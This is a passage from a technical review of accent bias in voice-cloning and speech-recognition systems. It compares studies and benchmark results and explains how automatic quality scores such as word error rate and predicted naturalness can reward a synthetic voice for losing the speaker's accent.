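| MOSS-TTS v1.5 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 7.10 | 7.26 | 7.98 |
| dots.tts | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 4.27 | 4.49 | 5.15 |
| Higgs TTS 3 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 5.52 | 6.17 | 6.76 |

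Scottish speakers show no clear disadvantage in speaker similarity, and score slightly higher than Americans in four of the five models. Predicted naturalness is similar for Scottish, Indian and American speakers, differing by at most 0.14 points within any of these models. Word error rates are also about the same.

Indian speakers have the largest spectral distance in every row, and Jin and colleagues found that this held on average across the models they tested. Replacing Indian vowels with American ones would increase the distance, but so would getting the timbre wrong. In all five models, Canadians had smaller spectral distances than Americans, and speakers from England had larger ones, so the results don't simply favour American accents. Each group has so few people that a couple of unusual voices could produce these differences. Jin and colleagues warn against using the single-speaker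 groups to rank accents.

The benchmark also tested F5-TTS and MaskGCT, the two systems that did badly on Scottish accents. Across all 40 VCTK speakers, F5-TTS got 2% of words wrong, and speaker verification software accepted 98% of its clones as the same person. MaskGCT had the same word error rate and slightly higher speaker similarity. A developer who looked only at these figures would have little reason to suspect that Scottish listeners scored the systems' accents at 2.0 to 2.5.

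### A comparison of standard and accented Mandarin

A fair comparison between accents needs listeners to judge both a mainstream group and a less favoured one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in Mandarin in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*. They cloned the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents, giving each of three commercial services (ElevenLabs, MiniMax and AnyVoice) about 20 seconds of speech per person. Listeners then compared each clone with a real recording of the same sentence.

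Overall, the 67 listeners judged clones of accented speakers to be less like the originals than clones of standard speakers were. For AnyVoice, the estimated odds of a rating above any given point on the scale were about 3.7 times as high for a standard speaker's clone as for an accented speaker's. The ratio was about 3.4 for MiniMax. For ElevenLabs it was about 1.3, too small to distinguish from no difference. However, listeners rated ElevenLabs' clones much less like the originals than the other systems' clones in both groups, so an accent may have had less room to lower the ratings.

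Yang and colleagues also measured similarity automatically with five networks that recognise speakers. In all five, clones of accented speakers were further from the originals, and in three of them the difference was statistically significant. But some people's recordings vary more than others', so the researchers subtracted each speaker's natural variation:

clone divergence = average distance from original to clone − average distance between originals

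The table shows the calculation for ECAPA-TDNN, a widely used speaker network.

| Average distance | Standard speakers | Accented speakers |
|---|---|---|
| From original to clone | 0.416 | 0.491 |
| Between originals | 0.337 | 0.417 |
| Clone divergence | 0.079 | 0.074 |

After this adjustment, the difference between the groups disappeared in all five networks. Accented speakers' clones were further from the originals mainly because the originals differed more from one another. RVCBench's speaker similarity scores don't include this adjustment, so some models' lower scores for Indian speakers could also reflect more varied original recordings.

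The listeners still heard a difference that the adjusted distances did not capture. Yang and colleagues think this is because accent contributes to a person's recognisable identity in a way that networks trained to tell speakers apart don't represent well.

The two groups of speakers came from different corpora, which weakens the comparison. The accented recordings come from a corpus of conversational speech, and the standard ones from a corpus made for training synthetic voices. Casual speech tends to be less regular than reading aloud, which could explain why the accented speakers' original recordings varied more. This difference might also make a clone's more regular delivery sound less like the speaker, even if the accent were perfect.

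### Why a clearer clone may have lost its accent

The listeners in the Mandarin study also rated how easy each clip was to understand. They rated clones higher than real recordings for both groups of speakers, with a larger gain for accented speakers. Greater clarity is useful for some purposes, but a clone can become clearer by losing the speaker's accent, because listeners usually find an accent easier to follow the closer it is to one they know.

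If an Indian speaker's "three" sounds like "tree" to a listener from Texas, a clone that says the word with an American th will be understood immediately. The clone's intelligibility score rises because it has failed to reproduce the speaker's pronunciation.

Clarity can also improve for harmless reasons, such as less background noise or a steadier pace. The standard speakers in Yang and colleagues' study provide a rough estimate of these effects, because their clones had no regional accent to lose. As a hypothetical example, if their average rating rose from 4.6 to 4.8 while that of the accented speakers rose from 3.5 to 4.3, about 0.2 points of the accented speakers' gain could be due to cleaner sound and delivery, and flattening might explain the other 0.6. This method would tend to overestimate flattening, because a speaker who starts at 4.6 has little room to improve and a tidy delivery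 improves casual recordings more than carefully read ones.

Testing listeners who share the speaker's accent could help separate the explanations. They should benefit from less noise as much as anyone else, but they would gain little from hearing a standard accent instead of their own. If a clone were clearer to outsiders but no clearer to these local listeners, flattening would be the likely cause. Yang and colleagues could not make this comparison because they excluded everyone from the accented speakers' dialect region to keep familiarity from affecting the ratings.

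The accented speakers' clones were clearer than the originals but also sounded less like them. A weaker accent would produce both changes, so this result is more informative than a gain in clarity alone. However, the researchers compared group averages, so the findings don't show that the clips that gained the most clarity also lost the most likeness.

The same problem affects speech recognisers. Zhong, Richmond and colleagues left word error rate out of their evaluation of AccentBox because a high rate could mean either that the speech was unclear or that the intended accent was stronger. A low rate is equally ambiguous, as the Chatterbox clones of Singapore speakers showed.

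### Recognising a clone of oneself

Zhong, Ross and colleagues took the 87% figure mentioned earlier from *When Text-to-Speech Speaks in Your Voice* (2026), in which Ariadna Sanchez and colleagues asked people to distinguish recordings of themselves from clones of their voices. The participants relied mainly on accent and prosody.

If half the clips were real, guessing would have produced 50% accuracy. A person who notices a difference in a share d of the clips, and guesses for the rest, will be right with probability:

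d + (1 − d)/2

For this to equal 0.87, d must be 0.74. On these assumptions, participants noticed something wrong, or were sure that nothing was, about three quarters of the time.

This is a stricter test than asking whether a clone resembles the speaker, because one wrong vowel can be enough to identify an otherwise very good clone. The 87% therefore doesn't measure how much of an accent the clones had lost. Prosody includes habits unrelated to accent, such as where a person pauses. People may also describe their reasoning inaccurately, especially if they have no words for other flaws in the sound.

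*VoiceMorph* (2025) reports a related experiment in which people heard progressively altered versions of their own voices. They stopped recognising themselves at about 35% alteration, and they too said they relied on prosody. They took longest to respond to clones of themselves, as one would expect if a clone has the right timbre but an unfamiliar way of speaking.

Someone who records their voice before losing it to illness will hear the clone as these participants did, so a high rating from strangers is poor evidence that the clone will suit that person.

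### Flattening and unequal flattening

There is good evidence that cloned voices lose some of the speaker's accent, at least for the systems and speakers tested. Scottish listeners heard this loss in clones of Scottish voices, American listeners thought clones of non-native speakers sounded more native than the originals, and the Mandarin results are consistent with the same explanation. Because the studies used different systems, speakers and methods, a single flaw is unlikely to account for all of their findings.

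The evidence that cloning favours American speakers is weaker, because bias is a difference between two losses:

bias against Scottish speakers = accent lost by Scottish clones − accent lost by American clones

Measuring bias towards American English requires comparing how much accent similarity is lost when American and other speakers are cloned. If Scottish clones lost 1.5 points and American clones lost 0.2, the bias would be 1.3 points. If American clones also lost 1.5, because the system gave Texans and New Yorkers the same general American accent, the system would be flattening accents but would not be biased against Scots. The Scottish test measured only the loss for Scottish clones. RVCBench included Americans but did not measure accent, and the Mandarin study compared two groups in a language with a different standard accent.

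The clones of L2 speakers moved towards mainstream accents. This is some indirect evidence of bias, because such a shift would change a speaker's accent less if it were already mainstream. But the classifier's mainstream group included British and Australian English as well as American, so the result supports a bias towards established L1 varieties more strongly than a bias towards American English in particular.

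How much of the accent is lost also depends on the system. F5-TTS scored lower than MaskGCT on both Scottish voices, and CosyVoice 3 did not show the loss of Singapore accent that Chatterbox did. A result for one cloning system therefore may not hold for another, or for the next version of the same product. Adding American voices and American listeners to the Scottish and Australian test would allow a comparison with American accents for the systems tested.

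## The same disparity in speech recognition

Researchers have compared American English with other accents and varieties far more often in speech recognition than in voice cloning. In the best-known comparison, from 2020, Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested recognisers from five companies on more than 2,000 clips from interviews with Black and white Americans. On average, the recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret*. Some transcripts were practically useless, with at least half the words wrong in over 20% of the clips from Black speakers and under 2% of those from white speakers, as Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports.

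Koenecke suspected that the companies had trained their recognisers mainly on white Americans' speech, but a test of finished products could not confirm this. The gap was just as large when people said the same words, so vocabulary doesn't explain it. Differences in recording quality or region may have contributed, because the two groups' recordings came from different interview collections and the white speakers all lived in California.

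*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open recognisers on about 26,000 recordings from a Meta collection in which American speakers all read the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate with every recogniser. The most accurate one, Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. For OpenAI's Whisper-large-v3, the figures were 10.3% and 9.4%, too close to tell apart.

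The difference between the two error rates fell from 16 percentage points in 2020 to under 6 for Qwen3-ASR, but their ratio rose from 1.8 to 3.0, so whether this is progress depends on the measure. Short prompts read aloud are also easier to transcribe than interviews, so some of the drop in errors comes from the change in test material.

Part of the disparity comes from grammar. Many Black Americans speak African American English, which has its own grammar and pronunciation. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) measured one feature of each kind in 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", had the larger effect on the error rate for the whole utterance. Dropping the last consonant of a word such as "test" mostly affected that word. Larger or better-trained versions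 of the recognisers made fewer errors overall, but the effect of each feature did not consistently shrink.

A TTS system receives "She happy" as text, so it doesn't have to work out which words the speaker used. The part of the recognition gap that comes from grammar therefore has no direct counterpart in synthesis.

### Fourteen accents compared

For *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026) commissioned 129 hours of unscripted role-played customer service calls. The recordings had never been public, so it is unlikely that any recogniser had trained on them. Each accent had 10 to 16 speakers, and professional annotators transcribed the calls by hand. The table shows the average word error rates across twelve open recognisers and the rates for the most accurate one.

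| Accent | Average of 12 recognisers | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Australian | 6.2% | 4.7% |
| General American | 7.1% | 5.0% |
| Southern US | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Irish | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| Canadian | 9.9% | 6.9% |
| African American | 10.1% | 7.2% |
| British | 11.7% | 9.2% |
| South African | 11.9% | 8.9% |
| Welsh | 12.1% | 9.5% |
| Mexican | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| Indian | 13.9% | 10.3% |
| Scottish | 14.1% | 11.1% |
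| Chinese | 14.6% | 10.3% |
| Singaporean | 14.8% | 10.9% |

Error rates for Singaporean speakers were about twice those for General American speakers, even with the best recogniser. But error rates didn't simply rise with distance from American English. Australians had the lowest rate, and Canadians, whose accent is close to the American one, had a rate about 40% higher than Americans. With so few people per accent, a couple of fast talkers or poor microphones could change a result considerably. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2024 test in which Whisper was, by contrast, more accurate on North American accents than on Australian ones. The annotators also kept local words, such as Singaporean particles, in the transcripts, so leaving out "lah" counted as an error even if the recogniser handled the accent well.

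The Indian average depends heavily on Whisper-large-v2, which got 33% of words wrong. Without it, the average would be 12.2%. Ginjala and colleagues found a similar failure in the next version. On 511 Indian-accented clips from Common Voice, Whisper-small had an error rate of 17.6%, Whisper-medium 13.2%, and the much larger Whisper-large-v3 19.0%. Half of Whisper-large-v3's errors were words that nobody had said, often in repeated phrases. Yet in Beck and colleagues' recordings, the same model got only 11.9% of words wrong for Indian speakers, compared with an average of 15.0% across all the accents. Results from one dataset can therefore misrepresent how well a recogniser handles an accent.

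A recogniser's design may matter as well as its training data. Ginjala and colleagues compared three recognisers of roughly similar size that compress the audio by different amounts before passing it to a language model. With the least compression, the highest error rate for any accent was 1.8 times the lowest; with the most, it was 3.3 times. The researchers suspect that compression discards fine phonetic detail, as some speech tokens do in TTS. However, the recognisers came from different companies and were trained on different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of compression.

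### Whether the gap is closing

Metzger and colleagues ordered their 16 recognisers by release date, from October 2021 to November 2025. In each of eight datasets, they tracked the gap between a standard accent and the accent with the highest average error rate. The gap narrowed significantly in only two. In one, a set of recordings from the British Isles, it widened again with each of the last four releases, and the newest recogniser's gap was equal to the average for the whole period. In the other, L2-ARCTIC, even the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had an error rate 10 points higher for that accent than for American English.

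With 16 recognisers, a correlation between release date and gap has to be stronger than about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest improvement. The developers also had different goals. Meta, for example, designed MMS to cover more than a thousand languages. On one set of English sentences, its error rate for people whose first language was Nkore, spoken in Uganda, was 65 points higher than that of the Whisper model released before it.

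When a new release performed worse than the one before, the decline was usually smaller for American English. Metzger and colleagues attribute this to what developers choose to test. Of the 61 evaluations described in the recognisers' technical reports, only 12 took accent diversity into account. A developer who never tests Nkore-accented speech won't notice that a new model handles it badly, but a similar failure on American speech would show up in the standard tests.

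Much of the disparity seems to come from the software rather than from some accents being harder to understand. *Investigating Accent Bias in AI Intelligibility of L2 English Accents* (2026) compared Apple's Siri and Google Assistant with five human experts, using English test responses from 40 speakers of Arabic, Chinese, Korean and Spanish. The accuracy of the assistants' transcripts varied with the speaker's first language, while the experts' did not. However, the sample is small, and experts may be unusually good at understanding unfamiliar accents.

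### An experiment on the training data

In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong and colleagues tested the role of training data by fine-tuning copies of a recogniser on different sets of recordings, changing one property of the data at a time. For English, they used recordings by audiobook readers whom LibriVox's accent table lists as American. They then tested the recognisers on second-language speakers with Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese accents, none of which were in the fine-tuning data. They measured character error rate, which is calculated like word error rate but counts characters instead of words.

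The first experiment kept the total at five hours of speech and divided it among different numbers of readers.

| Readers | Minutes from each | Character error rate on L2 accents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 17.3% |
| 10 | 30 | 15.9% |
| 15 | 20 | 15.7% |

When all five hours of speech came from a single reader, the error rate was 19.8%. Adding more readers lowered it, and most of the improvement came from the first ten. Spanish and Mandarin recognisers also did better on unfamiliar regional accents when the same amount of speech came from more people.

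Adding hours of speech from one person helped much less. The researchers trained recognisers on up to 40 hours from one American reader. Errors on American speech kept falling, but the error rate on L2 accents stayed at about 20%. Extra hours helped when they came from many readers.

The last experiment varied the number of accents. The researchers started with 20 American readers, with an hour of speech each, and replaced up to four of them with readers with other accents (one Irish, one British, one Canadian and one New Zealand). They kept Americans in the majority because real datasets are similarly uneven. In GLOBE, by their count, almost 70% of the speech has a US label and about 25% an England label. The error rate fell slightly with the first additions and then rose again, so extra accents brought little benefit.

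The number of speakers therefore mattered most, but the accent result is limited because all the added accents were L1 and all the test accents were L2. A New Zealander's vowels give a recogniser little information about how a Hindi speaker pronounces "three". The experiment didn't test whether adding Hindi speakers to the training data would help other Hindi speakers.

There is better evidence that recognisers improve when trained on more speech from the groups they serve badly. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes using a dialect classifier to select recordings of African American English, then fine-tuning a recogniser on them. This lowered the error rate for that variety by 7.7% and the disparity with mainstream American English by 38.9%, both in relative terms. A small improvement can remove much of a gap if the gap is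 already small. For example, if the error rates were 10% and 8%, lowering only the first to 9.23% would cut the difference from 2 points to 1.23, a reduction of 38.5%.

Yong and colleagues' finding about speakers probably applies to TTS, since a model needs many voices to separate accent from timbre, but their finding about accents probably doesn't. A recogniser that has learned to ignore differences among fifteen Americans can also ignore some of the differences between an American and a Korean speaker. A synthetic voice has to reproduce those differences, and American recordings don't show how a Korean speaker pronounces "three". The accent finding therefore doesn't justify leaving accents out of TTS data.

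### When a model scores the speaker

Multimodal models, which accept audio as well as text, can assess a spoken answer as well as transcribe it. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) reported in November on a University of Washington study of interviews and tests. Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than British and American speakers, even when the script was identical.

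Using one script rules out differences in what people said, but the scores alone can't show why some were lower. The model may have misrecognised some words and so assessed a worse answer than the person gave. It may also have recognised every word and still given a lower score because of the accent. Better recognition could reduce the errors caused by misheard words, but it wouldn't correct scores lowered because of the accent itself.

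Researchers could separate the effect of recognition errors from that of the sound itself by having the model transcribe each recording, then score the transcript as plain text. Suppose the recordings score 8.0 for American speakers and 7.0 for Nigerian speakers, and the transcripts score 8.0 and 7.6. Recognition errors would then explain about 0.4 points of the one-point gap. The other 0.6 would come from something in the sound, such as accent, pace or hesitation. The recordings would have to match in pace and hesitation before researchers could attribute the difference to accent. Whether pronunciation should affect the score depends on the assessment, since a test of spoken English may include it among its criteria but a job interview usually has no reason to.

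*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) gives some evidence of recognition problems in similar models. Two commercial speech models answered 93.8% and 94.6% of spoken comprehension questions correctly when the voice was General American, and 88.1% and 89.8% when it had a Mandarin accent, so the share of wrong answers nearly doubled in both. Because these questions have correct answers, the gap is less likely to come from a biased judgement of the speaker than a gap in interview scores would be. However, the test voices appear to have come from a Gemini speech synthesiser, which may have weakened or exaggerated the accents.

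### How recognition and synthesis affect each other

Many TTS developers use recognisers to filter their training recordings, so a recogniser's weakness on an accent can reduce that accent's share of the data. In the earlier illustration, a strict filter kept 74% of sentences in a standard accent and 28% in another. If the second accent made up 10% of the original recordings, its share after filtering would be:

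(0.28 × 10) / (0.28 × 10 + 0.74 × 90) ≈ 4%

Mojarad and Tang cite evidence of a similar effect in text, where common quality filters remove documents in African American English more often than those in mainstream American English.

Synthetic speech also affects recognition, because developers use it to produce accented training data for recognisers. If a TTS model makes an Indian accent sound partly American, the recogniser learns from the result as an example of Indian-accented speech. It may then remain poor at recognising Indian speakers and again remove their recordings from the next TTS dataset. Each step is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured the whole loop.

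*Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (Halychanskyi, Bozdag et al., 2026) investigates when synthetic accented speech helps. The researchers adapted an American TTS model to one Indian and one Korean speaker, using ten sentences from each, or about 36 seconds of speech. A large language model then edited the phonemes to imitate the accent, for example by changing "will" to "vill". The researchers fine-tuned a recogniser on 500 synthetic sentences and tested it on real recordings of the same speaker and two others with the same accent. The table shows the average word error rate across the three speakers of each accent.

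| Fine-tuning data | Indian English | Korean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| Synthetic speech adapted to the speaker | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| The same, with edited phonemes | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| Real accented recordings | 11.4% | 12.7% |

Synthetic speech with edited phonemes gave roughly 60% to 70% of the improvement that real recordings gave. It also improved recognition of the two speakers whose voices the TTS model had not copied, so the recogniser had not just learned one person's timbre.

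The researchers then replaced phonemes at random, changing as many as the language model had. The random changes worked almost as well for Indian English and only modestly less well for Korean English, although the audio was often unintelligible. Whisper got 47% of the words wrong in the randomly edited Indian English audio and 93% in the Korean English audio. For Indian English, even using the phonemes that human annotators had marked in real accented speech usually lowered the recogniser's error rate by less than a percentage point compared with random ones. Much of the benefit of editing therefore seems to come from making the recogniser more tolerant of varied pronunciation.

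The accent itself may still have mattered, because the random versions also used a voice adapted to the accented speaker. For Indian English, that step alone had raised accent similarity from 0.27 to 0.69. The experiment shows that the choice of phoneme edits made little difference once the voice already had some of the accent. A TTS model that reproduces an accent imperfectly can thus still help a recogniser, which would weaken the feedback loop.

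Synthetic speech was most useful when real speech was extremely scarce. With three real Indian English sentences, adding 500 synthetic ones lowered the error rate from 19.5% to 16.8%. It also made the result depend much less on which three sentences the researchers chose. The recogniser did better without the synthetic speech once it had about eight real sentences of Indian English, or about 25 of Korean English. Eight real sentences make up less than 2% of a mixture with 500 synthetic ones, so the synthetic speech probably diluted them. Giving the real sentences more weight might have avoided this, but the researchers did not try it.

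### How far the evidence applies to synthesis

The recognition studies make it more credible that TTS bias comes from training data. Developers train synthesisers and recognisers on some of the same collections, including LibriSpeech and Common Voice, and recognisers usually do worse on accents that are rare in them. Researchers have also reduced the errors by changing the training data, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. In Halychanskyi and colleagues' study, training on real recordings of one Indian speaker more than halved the error rate for two others.

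But even in recognition, unequal data doesn't fully explain the disparity. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of the Irish language in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect still performed better on some than on others. Some dialects may need more data, or the recogniser's design may suit them less well.

Another difference between the two tasks is that a recogniser can succeed by discarding the accent, while a TTS model must reproduce it. For example, random phoneme changes made a recogniser more robust but would train a synthetic voice to mispronounce words.

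A speech recogniser always receives a recording of the person it transcribes, but a TTS model may receive only text. With equal training data, a recogniser could therefore be accurate for Singaporeans, and a text-only TTS model could still have no indication that the user wanted a Singapore accent.

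## Why automatic quality scores can reward the loss of an accent

A speech recogniser that makes more mistakes on some accents gives a biased word error rate (WER) when researchers use it to grade synthetic speech. Developers also rely on predicted naturalness (UTMOS), speaker similarity and accent similarity. If a score stays the same when a voice loses its accent, it does not detect the loss. If the score improves, it is biased against the accent, and developers who optimise it have a reason to weaken the accent.

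### A model made more American on purpose

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Evaluation of Accent Similarity in Speech Synthesis*, calculated all four scores for XTTS, an open voice-cloning model, after trying to damage its accents. They fine-tuned it on LJSpeech, which has a single American reader, and expected it to get steadily worse at other accents. At several points in the training, they used it to clone speakers from Edinburgh. The first row of the table gives the scores for the speakers' real recordings, which have genuine accents but were converted to spectrograms and back.

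| Speech | WER | UTMOS | Speaker similarity | Accent similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 1.74% | 3.73 | 0.944 | 0.993 |
| XTTS as released | 1.26% | 3.91 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| After 30,000 steps of American training | 0.36% | 4.11 | 0.878 | 0.840 |
| After 90,000 steps | 1.90% | 4.12 | 0.873 | 0.830 |
| After 150,000 steps | 2.33% | 4.10 | 0.868 | 0.837 |

After 30,000 steps, the model's speech had a lower WER and a higher UTMOS score than that of real people from Edinburgh. A developer who compared it with the released version on those two scores would have chosen the version with the American training. WER later rose, perhaps because the model was getting worse overall, but UTMOS stayed high.

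The two similarity scores fell, as they should, but training on one reader also makes a model worse at copying other voices, which would lower both scores even if the accent survived. No listeners judged the fine-tuned versions, so the researchers assumed that the accent was lost. Their vowel measurements support this assumption, since the distance between the model's vowels and the real speakers' vowels grew from 178 to 218 on their scale in the first 30,000 steps. The American training may also have made the sound cleaner, which would be a legitimate reason for a higher UTMOS score.

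### Word error rate

A clone's WER can fall when it loses the speaker's accent, as with the Indian speaker's "three" earlier. *TokAN* provides more direct evidence, because it describes software that removes L2 accents from real recordings. The table shows the WER of an English-only version of Whisper on the originals, on copies the software encoded and rebuilt without converting the accent, and on the converted speech.

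| Speakers' first language | Original | Rebuilt only | Accent converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 31.1% | 28.5% | 18.1% |
| Mandarin | 20.8% | 18.0% | 11.9% |
| Hindi | 11.6% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| American English | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Conversion cut the error rate by 42% to 50% for the three L2 groups and slightly raised it for Americans, so cleaner audio can't explain most of the improvement. Some of the improvement may be real, since people might also find the converted speech easier to follow. The developers had used this recogniser's error rate as a reward during training, but that stage made little difference. The average error rate was 15.8% for the original speech, 9.9% for speech converted without that stage, and 9.2% with it.

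When Lertpetchpun and colleagues made a synthetic accent stronger in their Accent Vector experiments, WER rose and UTMOS fell. They attribute the errors partly to Whisper's bias towards native speech.

### Predicted naturalness

UTMOS scores a clip without a reference recording or any information about the intended accent, so it can't lower the score of a Scottish speaker's clone for sounding American. It was trained on listeners' ratings of English speech from synthesis and voice-conversion systems built in 2020 or earlier.

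UTMOS can miss even obvious mistakes in pronunciation. For *Investigating Human-Model Discrepancies in Speech Quality Assessment via Acoustic and Prosodic Perturbations*, Takagi, Kawamura and colleagues (2026) generated Japanese sentences with the wrong pattern of high and low pitch, a serious error because pitch helps to distinguish words in Japanese. Fifteen native listeners gave the correct versions an average score of 4.00 and the worst versions 2.16. The UTMOS scores were 3.44 and 3.47, and the scores from five other predictors changed by no more than 0.1 points. All six predictors were trained without any Japanese speech, so they might do better on English intonation.

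UTMOS seems to be biased against L2 accents as well as unable to judge them. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* compared UTMOS scores for recordings of real Japanese speakers of English with native speakers' ratings of their proficiency. More proficient speakers tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.42. The correlation rose to 0.55 after software cleaned up the recordings, so background noise did not cause it.

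UTMOS may have learned this bias from people. In the same study, 320 listeners rated the naturalness of clips of Japanese and American speakers, and their ratings also correlated with proficiency at about 0.5. A related predictor, SSL-MOS, also scored Americans higher on average, but among the Japanese speakers it gave higher scores to the less proficient. So the direction of the bias within an accent can depend on the predictor.

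A predictor can also reflect some raters' opinions more closely than others'. *MOS-Bias* (2026) examined a predictor trained on ratings averaged across men and women. Its predictions were closer to the men's ratings, with an average squared error of 0.37 versus 0.43 for the women's. A panel of mostly American listeners could produce a similar imbalance between accents, but this experiment didn't test that.

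### Speaker and accent similarity

The speaker similarity score depends on accent as well as timbre. Recordings rebuilt by *TokAN*'s software scored 0.59 for similarity to the originals, but the score fell to 0.37 when the software also converted the accent.

However, a clone that flattens the speaker's accent can still score higher if its timbre is a very close match, as happened with Chatterbox's clones of Singapore speakers. A clone that keeps the accent may score lower if its timbre is slightly off.

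The labels in a network's training data limit what accent similarity can measure. If everyone from Glasgow and Aberdeen is labelled "Scottish", training doesn't reward the network for telling them apart, and a clone that gives a Glaswegian a generic Scottish accent may score no lower for it. These networks can also confuse accents with voices, so a clone that weakens the speaker's accent but has the right timbre may score better than it should.

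Scores based on an accent's probability can be even more misleading. In the *TokAN* comparison, a classifier gave the output of another system, Vevo, a 95.5% probability of having a native accent. But listeners rated its accent strength at 40.5 out of 100, not much below the 47.4 they gave the original L2 speakers, and Whisper got 29% of the words wrong when transcribing it. *TokAN* attributes this to the classifier checking whether sounds resemble those of native speakers, not whether they are the right sounds for the sentence.

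### How the scores compare with listeners' ratings

Huang and colleagues' CodecMOS-Accent dataset provides the most extensive comparison of these scores with human ratings. They took five recordings from each of 32 VCTK speakers, who had ten accents between them, and produced a version of each recording with each of 24 open systems. Nine were codecs, which compressed and rebuilt the recording, and 15 were voice-cloning systems. With the originals, this made 4,000 clips. Twenty-five listeners each rated 784 clips for naturalness, speaker similarity and accent similarity, giving 19,600 sets of ratings. Nineteen of the listeners were from the US, three from England, two from Canada and one from Scotland.

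The table shows how closely the automatic scores correlated with the ratings, first using each system's average and then using individual clips.

| Automatic score | Listeners' rating | System averages | Individual clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTMOS | Naturalness | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| UTMOS | Accent | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Speaker similarity | Accent | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Accent similarity | Accent | 0.81 | 0.31 |
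| WER | Accent | −0.07 | −0.03 |

Speaker similarity predicted the accent ratings better than accent similarity did, and WER was useless for predicting them. The correlation of 0.49 between UTMOS and the accent ratings comes largely from the codecs, some of which damaged every aspect of the speech. For the 15 cloning systems alone, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.13. The same calculation for speaker similarity gives about 0.87, so its correlation with the accent ratings doesn't depend on the codecs.

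The three cloning systems with the highest accent ratings (MaskGCT, VevoTTS and VoiceStar) were all among the five with the highest WERs. A developer who shortlisted systems by WER would have discarded all three. Some of the errors may have been real mistakes by the systems, such as dropped words.

The 0.96 for UTMOS and naturalness partly reflects how much the systems differed, as their average ratings ranged from 1.36 to 4.43. Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, tested whether UTMOS could pick the clip that listeners preferred from each pair. It was right 89% of the time on ratings from the collection used to train it, which contains many flawed clips. On clips from four recent commercial systems, it was right only 51% of the time, and choosing the longer clip worked just as well. Listeners often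 disagreed about those clips, so there was little consensus to predict.

### Why averages hide a bias against accents

A score can correlate strongly with ratings of systems and weakly with ratings of clips because averaging removes most of the random variation. Suppose that a score and the listeners agree perfectly about how good each system is, but that their ups and downs from clip to clip are unrelated. If S is the variance between systems, C the variance between clips from one system, and n the number of clips per system, the correlations are:

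individual clips: S / (S + C)

system averages: S / (S + C/n)

If C is twice S, the correlation is 0.33 for individual clips and 0.99 for system averages, with 160 clips per system. The observed correlations between speaker similarity and accent are fairly close, at 0.34 for clips and 0.90 for averages.

Comparing system averages also hides any bias that affects every system equally. All 24 systems worked from the same 32 speakers, so if UTMOS scored every Scottish clip half a point too low, each system's average would fall by the same amount and the correlation would still be 0.96. A developer could therefore rely on UTMOS to rank these systems for naturalness but be badly misled when using it to compare a Scottish voice with an American one.

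Zhong, Ross and colleagues found much weaker correlations with the ratings of their Scottish and Australian listeners. None of seven automatic measures correlated with the accent ratings above 0.30, and one speaker similarity score correlated at −0.32. These results are compatible with CodecMOS-Accent, because they are for individual clips, and Huang and colleagues' correlations for individual clips were also low. Zhong, Ross and colleagues also tested only three systems. One of them, SPARC, may well explain the negative correlation, since listeners could rate its clips highly for accent while the clips received low speaker similarity scores.

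The choice of listeners and reference clips probably matters too. MaskGCT had an average accent rating of 4.48 in CodecMOS-Accent, but Scottish listeners gave it about 2.5 and Australians about 3. Huang and colleagues' listeners compared each clone with the clip the system had copied, rather than a recording of the same sentence, so differences in pronunciation were harder to notice. The 4.48 average also covers ten accents, including American and Canadian, which may be easier to clone.

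### Ratings from listeners who share the accent

Huang and colleagues' listeners gave higher accent ratings when they shared the speaker's accent, averaging 4.24, compared with 3.96 from listeners with other accents. For the real recordings alone, the ratings were 4.83 and 4.65. The researchers suggest that people rate familiar accents more generously. As noted earlier, they also suggest that US-trained models match American expectations of naturalness, but they did not test this.

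The comparison can't separate the effect of the listener from that of the speaker. With 19 Americans on the panel and the speakers spread over ten accents, about three quarters of the same-accent ratings probably came from Americans judging American voices. If the systems cloned those voices better, the ratings would be higher even if listeners didn't favour their own accent. The gap was larger for all clips (0.28 points) than for real recordings (0.18), which fits that explanation, but there were too few real recordings to be sure that the gaps differ. Having American and Scottish listeners rate the same Scottish clips would keep the speaker constant.

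### A better listening test

Zhong, Liu and colleagues also looked for a listening test that detects a known difference in accent. Each listener heard a woman from Edinburgh say a sentence, followed by two versions in the voice of a man with a very similar accent. One was the man's real recording, rebuilt from a spectrogram, and the other was a clone made with XTTS, which makes noticeable accent errors. Listeners chose the version whose accent was closer to the woman's. Using a man and a woman made it harder to choose by timbre.

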